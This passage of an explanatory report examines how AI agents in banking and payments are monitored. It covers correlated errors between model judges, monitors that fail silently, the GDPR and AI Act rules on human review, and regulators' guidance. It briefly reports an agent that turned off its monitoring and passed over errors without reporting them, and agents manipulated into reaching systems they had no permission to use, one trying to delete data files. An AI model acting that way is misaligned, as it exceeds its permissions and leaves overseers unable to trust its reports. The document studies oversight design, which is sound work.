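| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
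| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models and 5 open-weight ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT, Claude and Grok were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07.

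The mixed panel's greater independence doesn't make its small models good monitors. The three leading judges voting together were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, by 71.3% to 68.0%. The effective number measures how much evidence the votes contain, so a firm still has to test which panel makes the fewest mistakes.

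Studies differ on whether a panel of models beats its best member. The panel did in *SynthAVE*, but in Kohli's test the best single judge matched or outperformed the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

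A panel may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for settling them, because a firm can send split votes to a person. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, so a person would have had to review the other 681, and 29 wrong answers would still have passed because every judge approved them. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so ordinary work should produce fewer split votes.

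People share errors too. Kohli puts the effective number for human annotators at 4.0 to 5.8, above the models' figures, but the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. A mistake that most people make would therefore count as correct, which inflates the human figure.

Checks that are only partly independent can still be valuable. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. But taking a majority vote within groups of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the groups had none. This is a favourable setting, because each version had already passed 200 tests and the average version failed on only about one case in 2,600.

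### How a monitor stops without anyone noticing

Machines have an advantage over analysts who clear alerts all day because they don't get bored. A program comparing account numbers is as accurate on its millionth payment as on its first. It is less clear that language models are this consistent within a single task. In a study by He and colleagues, a combined measure of hit rate and precision fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words.

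An automated monitor can also stop monitoring. The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, a Reuters report of 8 September 2026, describes an internal post by a Meta employee who had asked Muse, a consumer product in testing, to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Muse stopped reloading the page after about a quarter of an hour, passed over other errors without reporting them, and sometimes switched its monitoring off "for no apparent reason". This is one employee's account, and it gives no failure rate. The cause is unknown, as Meta did not immediately comment on the incidents.

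This type of failure is familiar, though. Citigroup's duplicate-order check was off for four months, and TD Bank left several scenarios off for 11 years. Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals as they tired but still caught many. A monitor that has stopped misses everything, and from the outside it looks the same as a working monitor that has found nothing wrong.

A failed monitor takes longer to notice when its alerts are rare. If a working monitor raises one alert a week on average, at random times, about 37% of weeks will pass without any. Three silent weeks in a row have a 5% probability, so a manager who waits for the silence to look suspicious could wait most of a month. A regular "still running" signal shortens the wait, but it shows only that the program is switched on. A firm can learn more by planting an error every hour to test whether the monitor catches it, and by comparing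 the number of payments made with the number checked. If 4,000 payments left the bank and the monitor examined 3,100, something is wrong even if every signal is normal.

A monitor can also detect a problem and have no effect. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language-model judge read each conversation, and a separate gate decided whether the conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

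The AI judge noted suspected faults in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies, and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations or basket contents under tone. The gate did not use these scores anyway, because its designers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed tests. The study covers one company's product, but a bank could easily make the same mistake by buying a judge whose warnings are logged and never read.

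An AI monitor can keep running while its performance changes. Suppose it scores each payment's riskiness out of 100 and the firm holds anything above 70. If the supplier updates the model and doubtful payments that used to score above 70 now score 65, they all go through, with no error message. The firm can catch this by running a fixed set of old cases through the monitor after every update and comparing the results.

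The data can also shift. An anomaly detector might learn that a supplier's invoices average €10,000, with a standard deviation of €1,000, and flag anything above €13,000. If the amounts are normally distributed, about one correct invoice in 740 exceeds that limit. If prices rise by 20% and the spread stays the same, about one in six will exceed it, and staff will soon learn to dismiss the alerts. If the average instead falls to €8,000, the detector will pass a mistaken invoice for €12,500, which is more than 50% above the new average. Retraining on recent invoices solves both problems if someone removes the incorrect ones first.

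### The case for machine monitors, and its limits

Even so, people are not the better choice for checking agents at scale. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 payments a month and 100 are wrong. A careful employee who checks a random 2% of the payments and spots 90% of the errors among them will catch 1.8 errors on average. A mediocre machine that spots only 50% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct payments can check every payment, so it will catch 50 errors and raise 999 false alarms. An employee could review all 1,049 flagged payments in less time than the 2,000 in the random sample.

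The automated monitor also applies the same criterion throughout the day, unlike the loan officers in the restructuring department. It can log every payment it examined and the result, whereas few banks could reconstruct what a human reviewer looked at months earlier. When an error surfaces, the firm can use the log to find out whether the monitor missed it and search past payments for similar errors.

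These advantages are large enough to justify machine monitoring of most high-volume work. But a machine that examines every payment may still fail to recognise some kinds of error. The 50 errors it misses may all be of one kind, and if so, it will miss that kind every month because its criterion doesn't change. A complete log is also limited, because it records the reason the agent gave for a payment, which may not be the real one.

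The monitor's hit rate may also be lower on the agent's own errors than in tests. Ghanem proposes a simple measure of this:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the agent's own errors / miss rate on errors planted independently

Suppose a monitor misses 10 of 100 errors planted by staff, but 30 of 100 errors the agent made itself. The ratio of the second miss rate to the first is 3, so a firm that relied on the planted errors alone would think its monitor missed a third as many of the agent's errors as it does. A ratio of 1 would mean that the monitor is as good at catching this agent's errors as planted ones. To calculate the ratio, people have to find a sample of the agent's real errors without the monitor's help.

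### What independence requires

Ghanem treats independence as a property of a pair of systems, because a monitor may be independent of one agent but miss the same errors as another. A monitor and an agent can have several things in common, and each causes a different kind of joint failure.

| What the two systems share | How they fail together | Remedy in the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One wrong record or summary misleads both | The monitor gets the delivery note from the warehouse system, not from the agent |
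| Model | Both misread the same document in the same way | The monitor uses a different model family, and fixed rules wherever possible |
| Supplier | One outage or faulty update affects both | The firm uses separate suppliers and never updates both systems on the same day |
| Permissions | A fault in the agent changes or disables the check | The agent cannot alter the monitor, its limits or its log, and the monitor can hold payments but not make them |

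Separate data and permissions are probably the most useful safeguards, because a firm can arrange them itself and verify that they work. Different models are also worth having, but studies disagree on how much they help. In *SynthAVE*, error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, while Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit from mixing models from different companies. Ghanem considers a different supplier weak evidence of independence, since suppliers train on much of the same public text and may build on the same underlying model. A different supplier does protect against an outage. The Asian Banker reports that the Financial Stability Board also worries about many institutions relying on the same few providers, which could lead them all to act the same way in a downturn.

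A monitor can also lose its independence from the agent after a firm has established it. If the team that runs the agent and the team that runs the monitor each reasonably switch to the highest-scoring model on the market, both systems may end up using the same one. Somebody has to be responsible for both systems together and measure the ratio again whenever either one changes.

Even two well-separated systems may follow the same instructions. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures in their 48 programs to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A payment policy can also be ambiguous. If it requires approval for "payments above €25,000", the agent and the monitor may both apply the limit to each invoice, when the finance director meant the total paid to a supplier in a day. A third model would probably interpret the policy the same way, so the remedy is for the finance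 director to rewrite it.

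## What courts and regulators require of human reviewers

A firm may choose whether a person or a machine checks its supplier payments, but it has less freedom with consumer loans because European law restricts decisions that a machine makes about people without human involvement. The leading judgment on these limits is *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 7 December 2023.

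### A score that was already a decision

Schufa, the German credit reference agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. After one lender turned down an applicant based on negative information from Schufa, the applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. Schufa disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against Schufa, so the applicant went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

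The dispute was over Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Schufa's argument would have left a gap in that protection. The agency calculated the score by machine but said it made no decision, while the lender made the decision but could say an employee took part. Neither would have had to explain to the applicant how the machine reached its result, and the lender couldn't have done so, because it didn't know how Schufa calculated the score.

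The Court closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. Calculating the score is therefore an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their case and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

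### What a nominal signature changes

After the judgment, a credit score still falls under Article 22 if a lender's employee simply follows it and signs the decision. The EU's data protection authorities had taken a similar view in guidelines they revised in 2018. They wrote that a firm can't escape the rule by inventing human involvement, and that a real review needs someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

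The judgment makes Schufa's legal position depend on how its customers use the score. If a bank's staff weigh the score against an applicant's income, savings and explanations, and often depart from it, the score may be one piece of evidence among several. If they follow it mechanically, Schufa has made an automated decision and needs one of the three exceptions, although it has no control over the bank's staff.

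The Court didn't define how strong the reliance has to be, and how much reviewers rely on a score is a poor measure of how good they are. Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 low scores. Reviewers at one read every file and approve 20 applicants, nearly all of whom repay. Reviewers at the other approve 200 applicants almost at random. The second lender relies less on the score, so it has the better argument that Article 22 doesn't apply, even though its reviewers can't tell good applicants from bad ones. The authorities' requirement that reviewers be competent should prevent this, but an outsider can count overrides much more easily than assess the reviewers' skill.

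Article 22 also doesn't require a person to review every decision. A lender that relies on one of its exceptions can automate the decision and provide a human reviewer only for applicants who ask for one. This may give a more accurate picture of human involvement than having someone sign every file.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The GDPR restricts automated decisions but says little about how a human reviewer should work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers this for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores. Systems that detect financial fraud or assess companies are not in this category. Neither are systems that only apply rules written by people, because the Act does not count them as AI. Article 14 might therefore not apply to the German traffic light that managers described as a set of fixed rules,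 but Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to the outside score it uses.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act also generally exempts systems already in use on the start date until their design changes significantly, so the duties may apply even later to some existing credit models.

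Article 14 has five paragraphs. The first requires a system's provider to design it, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while in use. The second sets the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In credit scoring, the most obvious risk is discrimination. The third requires oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, and lets the provider build measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. The fifth requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications and does not apply to credit.

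The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Example in consumer lending |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | An officer knows that the model is weak on thin credit files and notices when refusals suddenly double |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training and the screen design remind the officer that a confident recommendation can be wrong |
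| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows whether "8" means an 8% risk of default or a rank out of ten |
| 14(4)(d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | The officer can approve an applicant whom the system would refuse |
| 14(4)(e) | Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | Staff can halt automatic refusals after a faulty update and decide cases by hand |

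The clause on automation bias is unusual in naming a psychological weakness, but it requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals explicitly warned about a biased system followed it as often as a fair one. A provider could satisfy the clause with a training module and an on-screen notice without showing that they help reviewers catch more errors.

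Article 26 requires a lender that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A bank that builds its own credit model must meet the developer's duties as well as the user's. If a bank buys its model, oversight depends on the seller providing a usable override button and the bank employing someone who is allowed to press it.

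In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), legal scholars at KU Leuven, argue that human oversight could make decisions fairer because people can correct a system's bias, answer for its results, and bring empathy to an individual's circumstances. They conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. They criticise how it divides oversight between providers and users, and its lack of provisions on organisation-wide oversight or on how long human oversight should last. They also warn that explanations meant to help overseers can make them rely on the system too much.

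The Act also does not limit how many files a reviewer may handle in a day. At the Chinese bank, officers approved fewer low-status applicants on busy days, although their competence and authority were the same. Courts or regulators could address this by interpreting the duty to give overseers "support" to include enough time.

### How the Financial Stability Board's advice changed

Human oversight is one of 12 non-binding practices that the Financial Stability Board recommends to firms worldwide in its June 2026 draft. The draft describes them as a menu. The Board has no power to impose them, but national supervisors may draw on them.

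The Financial Stability Board's draft lists six common forms of oversight. Two are the human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements. The other four are:

- **AI-in-the-loop**, in which AI supports the people doing the monitoring, for example by sending them automated alerts.
- **Human-in-command**, in which people decide how much autonomy a system gets, set its limits and manage its overall effect.
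- **A kill switch**, which can shut a system down or hand its work back to people in stages.
- **Contestability**, which lets customers appeal, for instance against a loan refusal that they suspect was biased.

These forms require different abilities. Someone approving each decision has to find individual errors, while a person in command has to judge whether the system as a whole is fit for its task. An official who would miss one wrongly refused applicant might still see from a quarterly report that refusals had risen sharply in one region. Contestability depends on the customer noticing that something is wrong.

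The draft lets AI do some of the monitoring, which is sensible because a person could read only a small share of an agent's actions. People remain accountable, but because they did not see the decision, they can answer only for the choice of monitor, its limits and its testing. To make it easier to hold them accountable, the draft suggests that staff who did not design a system should monitor it after launch, and that firms should record who is responsible at each stage.

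The draft's advice to investigate rubber-stamping also applies to reviewers who override an agent so often that its aims seem out of line with the firm's. The draft also recommends performance measures that reward good oversight decisions. Without such measures, reviewers could override a few recommendations every week just to make their records look better, which would make their decisions slightly worse.

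The Board published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the report still recommends human supervision in proportion to a system's risk, complexity and autonomy, and lists the loss of staff skills among the dangers of AI. This loss is a particular problem for oversight because an officer who has not assessed a loan unaided for five years may no longer know enough to overrule the system well, even with the authority to do so.

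The main changes concern agents. CNA reports that the Board now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. The Board's new approval triggers let reviewers concentrate on fewer, more important cases, which should help if people find errors more reliably when errors are more common. The triggers work only if the agent cannot bypass them. DIGIT describes a large life insurer whose testers manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An agent manipulated this way might not ask for approval, so the limit has to be built into the payment system or database, not just written in the agent's instructions. The June draft had already suggested denying agents direct access to payment systems and requiring two authorisations above a set value.

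The Board dropped the comparison of agents with "synthetic employees". The comparison had some merit, since agents need identifiers, limited permissions and somebody responsible for them, but it could lead a reviewer to rely too much on an agent's past work. A manager who has checked a clerk's work for a year has good reason to trust it, because the clerk will probably reason the same way next month. The same record is weaker evidence for an agent, because its behaviour can change overnight.

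### Examiners in the United States, Britain and Singapore

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that American federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what the law previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks.

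The OCC's new supervisory framework concentrates on generative AI and agents. Model risk guidance from April 2026 covers conventional credit models and expressly excludes generative and agentic ones. The new framework creates no duties for banks, and according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Examiners may still refer to the framework when they judge a bank under existing standards, so a bank would be unwise to ignore it.

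The OCC's demands on reviewers resemble the European ones. The National Law Review reports that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or stop the system's actions, and that clicking a button may not count as meaningful oversight. Including capacity is useful because it could cover overloaded officers, whom Article 14 doesn't mention. The OCC also wants more human involvement when an action is hard to reverse. For example, a bank can unblock a customer's card in minutes but may never recover an instant payment to a criminal.

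The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into four tiers, based on seven factors such as the consequences of a decision, its reversibility and the system's autonomy. *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that real-time credit decisions fall into the highest tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting into the next, "high". Adding an underwriter can therefore move a system down a tier. That is reasonable if the underwriter catches errors, but if they approve everything, the bank gets lighter scrutiny for a system that behaves as it would alone. Steptoe's account refers to "meaningful" human approval, which gives examiners grounds to check whether the underwriter is actually reviewing the decisions.

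Britain relies on existing rules. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October after a recommendation from a parliamentary committee, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies. The examples also apply to tools that only support staff decisions, so a firm can't avoid them by saying that a person has the final word. According to the National Law Review, good practice includes trained oversight staff, clear escalation routes and human oversight that is more than a formality. The FCA also found firms without a formal process to test, challenge and approve their uses of AI.

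The duties behind the examples are binding, though the examples are not rules. These duties include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of Britain's version of the GDPR with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". These provisions allow more automated decisions than EU law does, as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result.

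The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 for all the financial institutions it regulates. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, then match their controls, including human oversight, to that rating. Breaking the Authority's guidelines is not an offence, but the Authority can count it against a firm when assessing the firm's risks. Singapore's 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency ask firms to let customers appeal against automated decisions and have them reviewed.

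| Text | Whom it addresses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make automated decisions about people in the EU | Binding law |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and users of AI that scores individuals' credit | Binding law, with these duties due from 2 December 2027 |
| Financial Stability Board practices | Financial firms worldwide | Voluntary |
| OCC framework | Examiners of national banks and other OCC-supervised institutions | Guidance for examiners, with no new duties for banks |
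| FCA examples | Financial firms regulated in Britain | Illustrations of how to meet binding rules |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Financial institutions in Singapore | Not law, but can affect supervision |

A bank that lends only in the United States has no general legal duty to have a person review an automated refusal. American law relies more on explanation, and requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

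### Ben Green's objection

The assumption behind all these texts is that a suitable, properly equipped person can catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, challenged it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found three approaches in the 41 policies he examined: restricting decisions made solely by machines, emphasising that staff may depart from a machine's recommendation, and requiring human involvement to be meaningful.

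According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality. Green argues that requiring it anyway can do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe. Officials can approve a system they would otherwise have rejected, on the grounds that a person will check it, and the agency and the supplier can blame that person when the system goes wrong.

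Green would instead place the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The justification would then need public review and democratic approval. Green was writing about governments. A bank can't seek democratic approval for its credit model, but its board or regulator could demand the same evidence.

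Lending experiments support much, but not all, of the first step in Green's argument, that people cannot oversee algorithms. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment failed to filter out bias, while evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* improved on an accurate algorithm. That claim is therefore too broad, but Green's conclusion needs only the weaker claim that nobody can take a reviewer's ability for granted, which the mixed results support well.

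### Three replies

Some defenders of human oversight say that it exists partly so that somebody answers for the decision. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a machine can't compensate a victim or be deterred by the threat of liability. This argument holds even if reviewers catch no mistakes, but it only justifies naming a responsible person, who could be the executive who approved the system rather than a reviewer. If the law instead blames a loan officer who has 11 minutes per file, it punishes someone who had little chance of preventing the mistake. The Financial Stability Board and the FCA limit this problem by keeping the firm responsible as well.

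**Contestability.** A reviewer who hears appeals has an advantage over one who reviews every file, because the applicant can supply facts the system lacked. Through an appeal, customers without an attentive adviser can themselves explain circumstances such as the German customer's severance payment. Appeals also support the empathy that Corrêa and colleagues want, because the reviewer has to consider one person's circumstances.

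An applicant can't contest a decision without knowing its basis. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

Appeals are a good remedy for unusual cases but a poor one for amplified bias. The number of people who appeal may be small. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 creditworthy applicants in a year, 5% of them appeal, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those cases. Only 40 of the 1,000 get their loans. Appeals are also unlikely to reveal that a model charges one group slightly more, because a customer who receives a loan can't see what an otherwise identical person would have paid.

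**Competence and authority.** A defender of Article 14 could argue that Green's evidence comes largely from badly prepared reviewers, and that the law now requires better ones. This argument has some merit. Reviewers in the lending experiments did better when they had more information and could see the reasons for the algorithm's output. Employees in Poland's job centres had little chance to correct an algorithm because their managers had forbidden them to overrule it.

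These duties remove known causes of failure, but a reviewer with a certificate, full authority and a clear screen can still miss most errors. Neither Article 14 nor the Board's draft sets a minimum hit rate or a maximum false alarm rate. At most, the draft advises firms to assess whether overseers are effective, and a firm can follow that advice by inspecting training records.

The replies justify keeping people in the process, though not always having them review every decision. They don't address the second step of Green's argument, that a reviewer's presence can persuade a firm to use a system it would otherwise reject. If a credit model is acceptable only because a person will correct its mistakes, the lender needs evidence that its own reviewers correct them before it uses the model on any applicant.

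## Deciding who should monitor whom

A lender that has measured its reviewers' miss rates can compare a human check with alternatives such as a second machine. It can't choose between them on miss rates alone, because an extra monitor helps only with the errors that the first one missed.

### How often two monitors miss the same error

Suppose that either of two monitors can stop a wrong decision, so the decision goes through only if both miss it. The chance of that is

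*m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates, and *r* is the correlation between the monitors' misses. If the misses are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the chance that both monitors miss is *m*₁ times *m*₂. The rest of the formula adds the joint misses due to correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each monitor's results have a standard deviation of √(*m*(1 − *m*)), and the square root in the formula is the product of these two standard deviations.

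The table applies the formula to 1,000 wrong decisions. All the rates are illustrative.

| Monitors | *r* | Wrong decisions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One machine that misses 10% | (none) | 100 |
| The machine and a person who misses 40% | 0 | 40 |
| The machine and the same person | 0.3 | 84 |
| The machine and a second machine that misses 10% | 0.8 | 82 |

The second machine is four times less likely than the person to miss an error, but it adds much less than an independent person would. It matches that person when 0.01 + 0.09*r* = 0.04, where *r* is its correlation with the first machine, so *r* must fall to about 0.33. Measured correlations between language models are both above and below 0.33, so a firm has to test its own pair.

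A correlation of 0.3 is strong for this machine and this person, because the highest possible value is 0.41, at which the person would miss every error that the machine missed. At 0.3, the person catches 60% of all the errors but only 16 of the 100 that got past the machine. The second figure is a much better measure of what the person adds.

Misses can be correlated even if neither monitor has seen the other's work. Ghanem explains this with a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee, in which some items are hard for everyone. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 errors are hard to spot. The machine misses 30% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest, while the person misses 80% and 30%. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 40%, but 60 errors get past both, instead of the 40 expected if their misses were independent. Showing the person the machine's answer first is likely to raise the correlation further.

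The person in the example may also be better than a typical reviewer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. A loan reviewer who missed 70% of errors would leave 70 of the machine's 100 misses in place, even if the reviewer's misses were uncorrelated with the machine's.

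### False alarms and reviewers' time

Suppose the 1,000 wrong decisions are among 100,000, and the machine wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It then raises 2,880 flags, 900 of them correct, and passes 97,120 decisions. A person would need about 8,100 hours to review the passed decisions at five minutes each. That is 135 hours for each extra error caught if the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's, and about 500 if the correlation between them is 0.3. If the person wrongly flags 5% of sound decisions, they would also object to about 4,850 of those the machine had correctly passed.

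The second machine would find 18 more errors. If its false alarms overlapped with the first machine's as much as its misses did, it would add about 400 flags, which a person could review in 34 hours. At this volume, the second machine is clearly the better purchase. But for a bank that makes 200 large corporate loans a year, reading time hardly matters, and a person's knowledge of the borrower may be worth far more than a second machine.

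These calculations assume that either monitor can stop a decision by itself. Many firms instead have a person confirm or clear the machine's flags, so an error gets through if the machine misses it or the person wrongly clears it. With the same miss rates and no correlation, 460 of the 1,000 errors would get through, compared with 100 if every flag stopped the decision. The true number would probably be below 460, since almost a third of the flagged decisions are wrong and people find common errors more reliably than rare ones. But a person who clears flags can only reduce false alarms, and will let through some errors that the machine caught.

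*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated errors in America's food assistance programme. When staff reviewed the AI's flags and also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review, their failure to correct flagged errors did more harm than the AI's failure to flag errors. Ordinary review could still catch an error the AI missed, but a flagged case got no second look. The simulation assumed that 80% of flags were right, so staff also spent time on false ones.

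A reviewer's miss rate also depends on how much checking the firm allows. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts of company statements, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. It caught about a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the original statements, and all of the errors when it could look up nine. The experiment didn't involve people, but a loan officer who has time to check only one figure in a memo faces the same limit.

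### Three policies

One approach is to have a person approve every consequential decision. The argument for it is that a person may know facts the AI lacks, can refuse to proceed, and can answer for the result. Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell Bank told American Banker that accountable people matter most in risk and credit, because details count there and staff still understand the situation better than the AI does.

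Supporters of having machines monitor AI agents, with people handling exceptions, point to the agents' speed. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, developed with eight companies including HSBC, Visa and OCBC. According to Charltons Quantum, the paper's premise is that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice. Under the proposal, as PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes it, banks would check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before it makes a payment or trade. People would set the limits and deal with whatever the checks stop.

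A firm can require human approval only for actions that meet risk criteria it has set in advance, as the Financial Stability Board now recommends. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB suggests that a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgement, but that assembling documents within tight permissions may not. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one AI customer-service agent in banking. A vendor has an interest in cutting that share, but at such a level few firms will pay for a person to approve every action. In Mills's *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs the decision-software company Taktile, would likewise reserve human review for cases where judgement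 matters.

Large banks combine these policies. JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Board in July 2026, calls human approval an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions. It also argues that oversight need not always involve a person in real time. It recommends triggers based on an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact, and would bar agents from some actions altogether.

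The practical difference between these approaches is how they treat actions that nobody thought to classify. If people must approve every consequential action, an unfamiliar one waits until someone decides whether it is consequential. Under machine monitoring, it goes ahead unless an automated check blocks it. With risk triggers, the outcome depends on whether the firm listed the actions that go to a person or the actions that don't.

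### Speed, reversibility, error type and accountability

**Speed.** Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When there is too little time, the firm can either let the machine act within fixed limits or not automate the action. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, goes further. It says nobody should build a process that can fail within seconds if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, a rule that would have excluded Knight Capital's router.

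A reviewer who has time to check one decision may not have time to check thousands. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, people will catch more errors by auditing a sample of a well-limited system's actions than by approving every action. This is plausible, but Ghanem did not test it.

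Exception handling saves time only if the machine sends people the right cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A bank choosing between agents should therefore ask how much review each one needs, because agents with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in staff costs.

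Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion, because an error that the firm can undo only costs it money. Firms can make some actions easier to undo. For example, if a bank holds the first payment to any new payee for two hours, a machine can approve the payment and an employee can still stop it if an alert arrives during the hold.

Requiring human approval only above a set value doesn't account for whether a payment can be reversed. With a limit of €25,000, a payment of €24,900 to a fraudster would go through without human approval, although it is just as hard to recover as one above the limit. Criminals who learn the limit will stay below it. Triggers that also cover new payees, changed account numbers and several payments to one payee in a day are harder to avoid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests human approval for decisions about vulnerable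 people, whatever the amount.

The choice of monitor depends partly on the type of error. A person with information the system lacks can correct an isolated mistake. Under any of the three policies, catching amplified bias requires both a machine to compare outcomes across groups and a person to judge whether the differences are justified.

AI systems may also be weak at noticing missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and combining the systems' output would also have combined their false alarms.

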